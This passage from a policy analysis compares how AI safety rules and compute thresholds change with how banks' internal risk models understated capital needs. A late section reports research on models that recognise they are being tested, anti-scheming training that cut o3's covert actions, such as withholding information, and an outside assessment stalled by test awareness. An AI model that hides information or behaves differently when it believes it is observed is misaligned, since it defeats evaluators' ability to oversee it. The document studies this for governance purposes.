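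A commitment matters most when keeping it is expensive. Anthropic paused because it thought pausing was wise, and it can end the pause as easily as it began it. Defenders of version 3.0 can cite the pause as proof that the company will hold back without a binding promise, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do under heavier commercial pressure.

Voluntary promises can take effect quickly. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised that the company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who have nearly the same access as its own risk staff and are free to publish. The evaluators had started work by November. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei was asking for had been law in the EU since August 2025.

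### Few decision-makers, weak obligations

| Instrument | Who can change it | Speed | Changes so far | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | President | One day to revoke | Revoked in January 2025 | Looser |
| California's SB 53 | Legislature and governor | About a year for a new definition | First recommendation due January 2027 | – |
| New York's RAISE Act | Legislature and governor; state office for some rules | Three months from signing to amendment | Amended before it applied | Mostly looser |
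| South Korea's decree | President and cabinet | Ten weeks from draft to force | In force only since January 2026 | – |
| China's generative AI measures | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Four months from draft to force | Technical standards added below them | More detailed |
| Anthropic's policy | Board | 4 weeks to 13 months between versions | Eight revisions | Mixed |
| OpenAI's framework | Company leadership | 16 months to first revision | Rewritten in April 2025 | Mixed |
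| Google DeepMind's framework | Company leadership | 7 to 9 months between versions | Revised twice in 2025 | Mostly tighter |

The speeds measure different things, so an average would be meaningless. Revoking an order takes less work than writing one, and the gap between two versions of a company policy includes months in which nobody was working on a revision. The table also leaves out bills that never became law, such as SB 1047, and including them would make legislatures look slower.

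China's measures show that a government can regulate a new kind of AI within a year, but one case cannot establish how long a typical government would need.

In the table, rules change faster when fewer people have to agree. But the instruments with the fewest decision-makers also tend to impose the weakest obligations, so it is unclear which explains the speed. Companies may revise their policies quickly because a board is small, or because outsiders have little reason to fight over a document they cannot enforce. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which took eight months to draft, is ambiguous in the same way.

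Comparisons within one organisation avoid some of this problem. Anthropic's board approved small clarifications four to six weeks apart in 2026, but more than nine months passed between version 2.2 and the rewrite in version 3.0, even though the procedure was much the same each time. A government that moved a compute threshold from statute to decree could probably update the number much faster, but it should not expect the same gain when it needs to replace the whole approach.

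## Studies of banks' internal models: did banks understate risk?

AI developers can rewrite their own safety policies within weeks. Banks have had a similar freedom since the late 1990s, when they began using their own internal models to calculate part of their capital requirement. Researchers have compared the risk estimates from these models with how the banks' loans and trades later turned out. Many banks understated their risk, especially when they were short of capital, though nobody has established how much of this was deliberate.

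Regulators accepted internal models partly because they could not keep up with the banks. Weber (2010) writes in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy* that new products and computing made banks' risks so complex in the 1990s that regulators turned to the banks' own models to understand them. Weber argues that this exposed regulators to capture, in which they come to serve the firms they supervise.

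### Trading losses above the forecast

Value-at-risk is a bank's estimate of how much it could lose on its trading positions over a set period, at a stated level of confidence. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk is $10 million at 99% confidence, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. The bank calculates the figure from past market data and chooses many of the inputs itself, including how many years of prices to use and how strongly it assumes different assets move together.

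The 1996 market-risk rules convert this estimate into a capital requirement. The bank multiplies its average one-day figure by √10, about 3.16, to cover ten days, and then by a factor of at least 3. With a factor of 3, a value-at-risk of $10 million requires about $95 million of capital. A bank that reports $8 million for the same positions needs only about $76 million.

Supervisors discourage this by back-testing, which means counting the days ("exceptions") on which the bank loses more than its reported value-at-risk. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. The factor stays at 3 for up to four exceptions, then rises in steps to 4 for ten or more.

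Even after the penalty, a bank can gain by understating its risk. Suppose daily results follow a bell curve and a bank reports only 80% of its true value-at-risk. It should have about eight exceptions a year, which raises the factor from 3 to 3.75. Since 0.8 × 3.75 = 3, its capital requirement ends up the same as if it had reported the true figure, and is lower until the exceptions accumulate. Because the factor stops at 4, a bank that reported half its true risk would still need a third less capital than if it had reported accurately. Only the supervisor could stop it, by rejecting the model.

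Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected value-at-risk figures and exceptions (days when losses exceeded the value-at-risk figure) from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks for 2002 to 2013. Accurate models would have produced an average of 0.63 exceptions per quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54. But they averaged only 0.09 before the financial crisis, when their models overstated risk, and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, when the models greatly understated it.

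The crisis caught banks in general by surprise, so Begley and colleagues also tested whether exceptions followed a fall in the bank's own capital. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. The estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for market conditions that affected all of them. Under simplifying assumptions, that increase corresponds to reporting a value-at-risk about 20% too low. Riskier trading alone can't explain the extra exceptions, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk and still have one exception in a hundred days.

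Their second test uses the step in the penalty at five exceptions. A bank that has had at least four in the past three quarters can expect a higher factor anyway, so it has less to lose from another one. Such banks averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. The difference is large, but it rests on only 24 observations above the step. A model that has just produced four exceptions may also be inaccurate and therefore produce more. Comparing only banks close to the step reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

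Sizova also found evidence of underreporting, in a larger set of disclosures. The amounts involved were modest, however. In 2008 the value-at-risk requirement averaged about 4% of core capital at the banks that Begley and colleagues studied, so understating it by a fifth would have saved them roughly 1% of that capital.

JPMorgan is one case of a bank's model understating risk. In January 2012 its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, exceeded its value-at-risk limit while holding a huge position in credit derivatives. At the end of that month the bank switched to a new model, which a US Senate investigation later found had cut the office's figure from $132 million to $66 million and so ended the breach. The bank's own inquiry found that staff ran the model through spreadsheets and copied data by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average,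 which made the model understate market volatility. In May the bank returned to the old model and restated its first-quarter figure from $67 million to $129 million. It lost about $6.2 billion on the trades.

Nobody showed that the spreadsheet error was deliberate, but the office wanted a lower figure, so its staff had little reason to question a model that produced one. An error that doubled the reported risk would probably have been corrected before May.

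### How a lower default estimate reduces capital

For loans, Basel II fixed the formula and let banks estimate what went into it. The main input is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. Under the simpler "foundation" version of this ratings-based approach, the bank estimates only that. Under the "advanced" version it also estimates how much the borrower will owe at default and what share of that the bank will lose. Leaving out an adjustment for the loan's maturity, the formula is:

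K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD]

- K is the required capital as a share of the loan.
- PD is the probability of default.
- LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. The foundation version originally set it at 45% for an ordinary unsecured company loan.
- N is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a point on the bell curve into the probability of a result below it. G is its inverse and converts a probability back into a point.
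- R is the correlation, a measure of how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together.
- 0.999 is the confidence level: losses should exceed the formula's figure in only one year in a thousand.

For companies, the correlation depends on the default probability:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) ÷ (1 − e^(−50))

Here e is the constant 2.718. The correlation falls from almost 24% for the safest companies to about 12% for the riskiest, whose defaults depend more on their own problems than on the economy.

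The term that starts with N is the default rate among similar borrowers in a one-in-a-thousand bad year. The formula subtracts PD from this rate, because the bank is supposed to cover expected losses separately, and then multiplies the result by the loss on each default.

With a default probability of 1%, the correlation is 19.3% and the bad-year default rate is 14.0%. Subtracting 1% and multiplying by 45% gives capital of about 5.9% of the loan. If the bank estimates 0.5% instead, the bad-year rate is 9.8% and the capital is about 4.2%. On €100 million of loans, the lower estimate reduces required capital by €1.7 million. Lowering an estimate from 10% to 9.5% would reduce it by only about €0.3 million.

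Banks gain most by understating the default risk of borrowers who already look safe, and those errors are hard to prove. Among 1,000 such companies, a default rate of 1% instead of 0.5% means five more defaults a year, which could easily be bad luck.

### Different estimates for the same company

A default probability describes the borrower, so two banks that lend to the same company should arrive at similar figures even if their loans have different terms. Behn and colleagues used this to test banks in Germany, where supervisors approved internal models one portfolio at a time from 2007. A company could have one loan from a bank that already used its own estimate to set its capital requirement, and another from a bank still waiting for approval. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not yet affect it.

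The data came from the Bundesbank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, for 2008 to 2012, and also recorded which borrowers defaulted. Across the 45 banks with approved models, average estimates were too low where they affected capital and too high where they did not:

| Loans | Average estimate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate sets the capital requirement | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Estimate does not yet count | 2.6% | 2.2% |

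The largest proportional error was in the quarter of model-based loans that looked safest, where banks estimated an average default rate of 0.06% but 0.53% of borrowers defaulted. If banks had put the actual default rates into the formula, this time with its maturity adjustment, they would have needed €6.1 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending in that group instead of €1.9. For all the model-based loans in the sample, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, an increase of 76% for the unsecured part.

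The €34.7 billion figure probably overstates gaming because the sample includes a severe recession, and the formula is meant to use long-run average default rates and add its own margin for bad years. The comparison within the same company is more reliable because both banks faced the same economy. By that measure, correcting the bias would raise capital by 12.5% to 17.5% for a loan with a typical estimate.

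The bias was greater for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. The banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when supervisors approved a model, a change that would have been easy to notice. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have ignored unfavourable "soft" information about new borrowers, such as doubts about a company's management, but the researchers could not observe this directly.

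Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, made a similar comparison in the United States. They studied 15 banks that took part in large syndicated loans, which several lenders make together, and compared each bank's estimated default probability with the median for the same loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's 69% above it. A bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower tended to report a default probability 0.07 percentage points lower. The link was stronger for large loans and for loans to private companies, which outsiders know less about. It also held within the same bank over time.

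Plosser and Santos did not compare the estimates with actual defaults, so the banks with less capital could have been right and the others too cautious. Some of the banks were also still in trial runs, in which the estimates did not yet affect their capital requirements. But the default probabilities reported by the banks with less capital did less to explain the interest rates those banks charged. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), also includes this result. Those banks seem to have priced loans using information that they left out when they reported the loans' risk.

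Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, looked at whole banks instead of individual loans. They followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After a supervisor approved a bank's internal model, the ratio of its risk-weighted assets to its total assets fell by about three percentage points. For the average bank, this raised the capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

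That fall alone is weak evidence of gaming, because the Basel Committee wanted to reward banks for adopting internal models. But the fall was concentrated among banks with little capital. It was also smaller in countries with stricter external audits and larger where a supervisor oversaw many banks that used models. Among banks that later failed or needed rescuing, those without approved models reported rising risk beforehand, while those with approved models and little capital reported falling risk.

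The main weakness is that Mariathasan and Merrouche could not see individual loans, so they could not rule out that banks had moved into safer lending. Accounting for different types of lending left them with only 148 observations. When they also allowed for differences between years, the average fall was no longer statistically significant, but the fall at weakly capitalised banks was.

### Supervisors' own tests

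Supervisors can ask banks to assess the same portfolio, so that differences in their holdings don't affect the results. The Basel Committee published two such exercises in 2013. In the January exercise, on trading, the capital that banks calculated for one diversified portfolio ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Part of the gap arose because national supervisors had set different multiplication factors.

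In the July exercise, on loans, the 32 banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. The differences could move a bank's capital ratio from a benchmark of 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, though most banks were within one percentage point of the benchmark. In a separate analysis of a larger group of banks, the Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights to real differences in the banks' assets.

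An exercise of this kind takes months, while a study of defaults takes years. It can show that banks disagree, but without defaults nobody can tell which bank is right. Banks also know that their supervisor will read the answers, so they may be more careful than usual.

The European Central Bank inspected the models themselves. Beginning in 2017, it used about 100 staff to carry out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. In April 2021 it reported more than 5,000 shortcomings. Correcting them had raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models examined. It still concluded that banks could keep using internal models once they had fixed the problems.

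The €275 billion is better evidence that the models no longer followed the rules than that banks had gamed the rules. Even if the errors were innocent, the corrections could have mostly raised requirements, because inspectors look mainly for missing capital and the rules tell banks to add a safety margin where their data are poor.

### Could the differences be honest?

The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, published a defence of internal models. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, replied that regulators should give up risk weights and use simple leverage ratios. Banks generally argue that their estimates differ because their borrowers differ, or because reasonable people use different methods.

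Differences between borrowers explain much of the variation between whole banks, as the Committee's July exercise found, but they cannot explain why two banks give the same company different default probabilities.

The argument about methods has better support. Berg and Koziol (2017), in *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings*, studied 40 banks and 17,000 companies in Germany over the same years as Behn and colleagues. Estimates for the same company varied widely, but consistent differences between banks explained only 5% of the variation. Stepankova (2020), in *Consistency of Banks' Internal Probability of Default Estimates*, found that banks disagreed less when more information about a borrower was available, as expected if they were honestly uncertain, but a considerable part of the disagreement was still systematic. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*,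 traced disagreement among American lenders to their models, their incentives and their access to private information.

The 5% still leaves room for a general bias big enough to affect a bank's capital. Disagreements about single companies largely cancel out across thousands of loans, but a bank's general optimism does not. Since the square root of 0.05 is 0.22, a typical bank's general bias is about a fifth as large as the typical spread of individual estimates.

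All four studies of gaming found that banks with less capital understated risk more, although the studies covered different countries and used different data and comparisons. Honest differences in method should not depend on how much capital a bank has. Poor modelling skill is also an unlikely explanation, since it should produce errors in both directions. Colliard predicts this pattern for strategic errors.

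Another innocent explanation is the winner's curse. If several banks assess a company honestly, the most optimistic one offers the best terms and gets the loan, so it ends up lending to borrowers it has overrated. This would affect new loans most, as in Germany. But an optimistic bank should charge less interest, and the German banks charged more on the loans whose risk they understated, an average of 8.8% against 7.9% on the loans whose estimates did not yet count. This suggests the banks knew about risk that they did not report, though Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from company accounts and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

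Banks can understate risk without committing fraud, and Behn and colleagues explicitly do not accuse them of it. A bank can lower its capital requirement a long way through choices that are each defensible.

### The repairs and how long they took

The 1996 rules included back-testing penalties, but these did not prevent the failures of 2007 to 2009. In July 2009 the Committee added a second value-at-risk measure, which banks calculate from a year of severe market stress. The later trading-book review replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. This makes it harder for a bank to ignore how large rare losses could be.

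Loan models have no comparable automatic penalty, and doubts about them predate Basel II. In May 2001 Jón Daníelsson and six other academics warned in *An Academic Response to Basel II* that statistical risk models gave biased forecasts. They worried more about bad models than about banks gaming them. By 2010 the UK's Financial Services Authority had found that banks calculated very different capital requirements for the same portfolio. Behn and colleagues circulated the first version of their study in 2014.

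The Committee proposed a new floor under internal models in December 2014 and agreed on the output floor three years later. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with both its own models and the standard method, and the figure it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard one. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At an 8% requirement, it then needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4 billion.

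The floor limits how much a bank can gain from gaming its models, but it does not prevent smaller understatements. If the models give €80 billion, the floor has no effect, even if honest estimates would have given €95 billion. The floor also applies to the bank's total, so a bank can understate the risk of one portfolio as long as it is cautious about others.

The US Congress had acted sooner. In 2010 it made the requirement for banks without internal models the minimum for all large banks, in effect a floor of 100%. Congress did not need agreement from other countries, and it was already writing a large banking law after a crisis.

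The Committee also ended the use of some internal models. VoxEU noted that risk-weighted assets had fallen relative to total assets at Europe's 50 largest banking groups between 2008 and 2014, while credit risk was rising in most countries. In March 2016 the Committee proposed to end internal ratings for several kinds of lending, including loans to financial institutions. *Basel plans modelling curb for billions in credit RWAs* quoted Thomas Hoenig of the FDIC saying the approach was "usually gamed pretty easily". The final package of December 2017 was milder and still lets banks estimate default probabilities for financial institutions and large companies, but they must use the supervisor's figure for losses. It bans internal models completely for shareholdings and operational failures.

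It also raised the lowest default probability that a bank may use for a company from 0.03% to 0.05%. The higher minimum would have done little about the German problem, since the banks' average estimate for their safest-looking loans was already 0.06%.

The next table shows the time from the academics' warning in May 2001 and from the Committee's exercises in 2013, using EU dates for the later fixes to the rules.

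| Repair | Agreed | Applied | Time from 2001 warning | Time from 2013 exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-testing penalties | January 1996 | End of 1997 | Already in force | Already in force |
| Expected shortfall replaces value-at-risk | January 2016 | Due January 2027 | 25 years 8 months | 14 years |
| Output floor at 50% | December 2017 | January 2025 | 23 years 8 months | 11 years 6 months |
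| Output floor at 72.5% | December 2017 | Due January 2030 | 28 years 8 months | 16 years 6 months |
| Some loan and operational models withdrawn | December 2017 | January 2025 | 23 years 8 months | 11 years 6 months |

Counting from 2001 is harsh, because nobody had data then on how banks would use the new formula. But even counting from 2013, more than eleven years passed before the first step of the floor applied to banks in the EU.

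Internal models made it harder to recognise that a capital requirement had become too low. Supervisors had to check hundreds of models, mostly one at a time, and a single model covers too few defaults to prove a small bias. Supervisors also did not see the interest rates that might have revealed that banks were understating risk. The Committee could have run its exercises on identical portfolios when Basel II took effect in 2007, and would then have known six years earlier that banks' models disagreed.

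## Measurements of how fast AI outgrows thresholds and tests

AI rules depend on measurements of the compute used to train a model and on the results of tests on the finished model. Developers supply most of both, much as banks supply their own risk estimates. Since 2023, the compute used to train the most advanced models has grown far beyond the EU's threshold, and models have become good at recognising when they are being tested.

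### Why regulators chose training compute

Training compute is attractive as a measure partly because developers know it early. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, that developers typically know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins.

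Compute also predicts performance. Erben and colleagues plot 231 language models whose errors in predicting the next word shrink steadily as training compute grows, a pattern called a scaling law. Cost rises with compute too, so a threshold applies mainly to rich developers. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimates that training a model at the EU's threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

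An outsider can estimate training compute in two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use. The other, for a text model, is to calculate roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the word fragments in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, but regulators rarely have the figures for either calculation. Ansari points out that existing thresholds rely on compute figures that developers report, with no independent technical check.

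Erben and colleagues think lawmakers likely chose 10²⁵ to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time. The dates fit this explanation. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, developers had announced only four of the models that Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, now places above the threshold: OpenAI's GPT-4 (at about 2.1 × 10²⁵), GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

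### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers, and could not confidently rule out another 22. When Epoch updated its other statistics in November 2026, this list still ended in mid-2025, so the current number must be higher.

Only nine of the 33 estimates are in Epoch AI's high-precision category. Epoch AI inferred many of the others from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Six of the 33 estimates are 1.2 × 10²⁵ or less, so a small error could put those models below the 10²⁵ threshold. Inflection-2.5 may already be below it, since its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be about 8.4 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI still counts the model because it outperforms Inflection-2, which reached 10²⁵.

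The European Commission should be able to do better, because providers have to notify it of models with systemic risk. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They projected how much compute developers would devote to training each year, divided it among models of different sizes following the pattern of recent years, and counted the models above that threshold.

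The forecast looks reasonable so far. Its median for the end of 2025 was 45 models. About a dozen of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list appeared in the first half of that year, and another dozen in the second half would have brought the total to 45. This was an easy test, though, because the forecast came out when the year was a third over. The median for the end of 2026 is 77, but Epoch AI's list is too old to check it.

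Other forecasts have been much less certain. Erben and colleagues' projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI does not count new versions built on the same training run, but some differ enough from the original to matter.

Raising the threshold to 10²⁶, the figure in California's and South Korea's rules, would reduce the number of models covered for only a few years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator has a limited number of people who can evaluate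 them.

### How far the frontier moves during a revision

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range is fourfold to sixfold a year, so the common rule of thumb that compute doubles every six months (fourfold a year) is at the slow end.

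If compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of gᵗ over t years. The next table shows this growth over some of the revision times in banking and AI.

| Revision | Time | At 4× a year | At 5× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's compute decree, draft to force | 10 weeks | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| EU's postponement of its high-risk rules | 8 months | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
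| EU's rules for general-purpose models | 2 years 8 months | 40 | 73 | 119 |
| A three-year revision | 3 years | 64 | 125 | 216 |
| Basel II, first draft to agreement | 5 years | 1,024 | 3,125 | 7,776 |

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 50 times the EU's threshold. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, they are now about 500 times the threshold, but leading developers seldom publish the figures that would confirm this.

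There are good reasons to expect training compute to grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles only every nine months. The top developers have increased their computing power faster than the world total has grown, and Epoch AI expects that to become harder as they take up more of the global supply. Their training runs have also become about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and developers may reach that limit around 2027. But even if training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, by 2.5 times a year, it would still grow nearly 100-fold in five years.

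These factors measure how much the largest training runs grow, not how much more dangerous the models become. A threshold far below the frontier still covers all frontier models, but it no longer distinguishes them from models that were advanced three years ago.

### Why a threshold can catch too many models and miss dangerous ones

Developers can make a model more capable without more training compute by improving their algorithms and data. They can also train a finished model further on selected tasks, often at modest extra cost. After release, a model may give better answers if it computes for longer on each question or works with other software. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that existing thresholds do not count computing done at the time of use.

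In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. Yet Epoch AI fits training compute since 2020 with a single trend, a fivefold increase each year. Ansari calls the claim that training compute determines capability false at the frontier. That is right if it means that the best models can no longer be ranked by compute alone. But compute still matters, since developers keep paying for five times as much of it every year.

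As training becomes more efficient, models with dangerous abilities can fall below a fixed compute threshold, even as the largest training runs rise further above it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. After three years at that rate, a developer could reproduce it with about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold. Over the same three years, the largest runs would grow from 10²⁶ to more than 10²⁸.

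A regulator would have to divide its threshold by 23 to keep covering every model with that ability, but multiply it by 125 to keep covering only frontier models. No single threshold can do both, so a regulator has to decide what its threshold is for before it can judge whether the number is out of date.

Erben and colleagues favor a threshold that follows the frontier. They recommend raising the EU's training compute threshold, which was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in September 2026, to 10²⁶, because the lower figure catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would lower a threshold only as a last resort, since that would bring in many old models. They would deal with dangerous models trained with less compute by other means, such as designating them individually. They also point out that society can adapt to a capability, for instance by using AI to defend against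 it, so a model that was risky at release may be less so later.

The argument is sensible for a small regulator, but it relies on someone noticing risky models below the threshold. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged that it might ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. They call this judgement subjective, and they cite Peppin and colleagues, who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the danger.

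Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem with ESM3. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if it can generate language, and ESM3 generates proteins. If it is not general-purpose, the rules on systemic risk don't apply to it, however much compute it used. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is also free to download for research. Qureshi and colleagues give the 10²⁴ figure for that version, but the formula above suggests that the figure belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The smallest would have needed less than 10²², a thousandth of the EU's threshold.

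### Developers test their own models

Testing a model's abilities directly should avoid many of these problems, and the AI Act requires it for models with systemic risk. But the provider runs the tests, chooses most of them, decides how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability, and interprets the results. It can make a defensible choice at each step and still get a reassuring result, as a bank can when it estimates how many borrowers will default.

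Outsiders do some of the testing. The EU's code of practice asks companies to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company cannot find a qualified one. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but Ansari notes that it does so by agreement with developers and has no legal power to require the tests.

Tests also go out of date, sometimes faster than compute thresholds. In 2023, researchers introduced SWE-bench, a set of real software faults for models to repair. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* records that the best score rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. Once models solve nearly everything in a test, evaluators can no longer use it to distinguish a capable model from a dangerously capable one.

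In February 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document describing its tests of the model, that the model had outgrown most of the automated tests for AI research ability. To decide whether the model was close to a dangerous level, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The employees' experience of using the model in their own work is valuable evidence, but their employer stood to gain from a low estimate of the model's ability.

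### Models that recognise tests

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and records of model behaviour from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use. They asked models to estimate how likely each one was to be a test. Given one test and one real case at random, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher estimate about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Models did better on records of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats, which is a concern because many of the most serious risks involve agents.

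The researchers in that experiment asked the models directly, but models also say unprompted that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that the model remarked on being in a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. The model probably recognised tests more often than that, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

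Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written principles against deception. Across 26 evaluations, its rate of "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding relevant information from the user, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

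The model often remarked in its written reasoning about being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness experimentally, the model took covert actions less often the more aware it was. Some of the large improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests, and the experiment cannot give a reliable rate of covert actions in ordinary use.

By 2026 the problem had stopped an outside assessment. Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further work, and it gave no formal verdict. Apollo's independence from Anthropic did not help, because the problem came from the model's behaviour.

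An AI model that recognises a test can behave differently during it and so distort the evaluation. Banking has no close equivalent. A bank's risk model is a set of formulas that produces the same figure from the same data whether or not a supervisor is watching. If the figure is too low, the bank's staff made a choice or a mistake, and a supervisor can question them about it. An AI regulator has to consider both the developer's choices and the model's own behaviour.

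### Checking estimates against what happens

The comparison with banks is otherwise a good one. A developer knows more about its model than the regulator does, and a finding of high risk can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. A developer that has fallen behind its rivals has the strongest reason to want a low risk estimate. Poorly capitalised banks had a similar incentive, and they understated their risk most. The same pattern is plausible among AI developers but not established, because the bank studies used data on thousands of loans and nobody has comparable data on developers.

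Some methods for checking banks could also be used for AI. Supervisors gave many banks the same portfolio to assess, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. When two companies get different results for the same model, the gap cannot come from differences in the model. But the comparison does not show which company is right, and a model may recognise both companies' tests as tests.

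Banks can eventually check their estimates against real losses. If a bank predicts five defaults a year among 1,000 borrowers, ten in one year could be bad luck, but 50 over five years would be very unlikely to be. Catastrophes caused by AI are too rare for this kind of check. Suppose developers have released 60 advanced models without a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 5% chance of one, the chance of no catastrophe in all 60 would still have been about 5% (0.95⁶⁰). A clean record of that length therefore rules out only risks above roughly 5% per release, which is far too high to accept, and it applies to the next model only if that model resembles the previous 60.

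Bank supervisors have a similar problem with the once-in-a-thousand-years losses in their capital formula, which no bank has enough history to check, but they can check the default probabilities that go into it. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be records of smaller and more frequent harms. Surveys by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos in June and September 2026, summarised in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. These surveys are useful evidence about everyday fraud and hacking, but a survey of individuals would probably miss a slow break-in at a power company, and it can't measure the chance of an attack that nobody has yet attempted.

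## Evidence on procyclicality and blind spots in bank rules

A few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence that the next model is safe. Under Basel II, many banks used default estimates that fell when few borrowers were defaulting, so a few years without heavy loan losses could lower a bank's capital requirement. Such a rule is procyclical, meaning that it requires less capital while risk is building up and more once losses arrive. Bank rules have also had blind spots, which are risks the rules did not measure. Both faults can make banks look safest shortly before a crisis.

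### How a capital rule can amplify a boom and a bust

In good years few borrowers default, so banks' models produce lower default probabilities. The required capital for each loan falls, so the same capital supports more lending. Easy credit pushes up house prices and company profits, which keeps defaults low for longer. When the boom ends, losses reduce banks' capital just as their models raise the estimated risk of borrowers who are still paying. Banks that can't raise new capital have to lend less. Some of the borrowers they turn away then cut their investment or default, which causes more losses.

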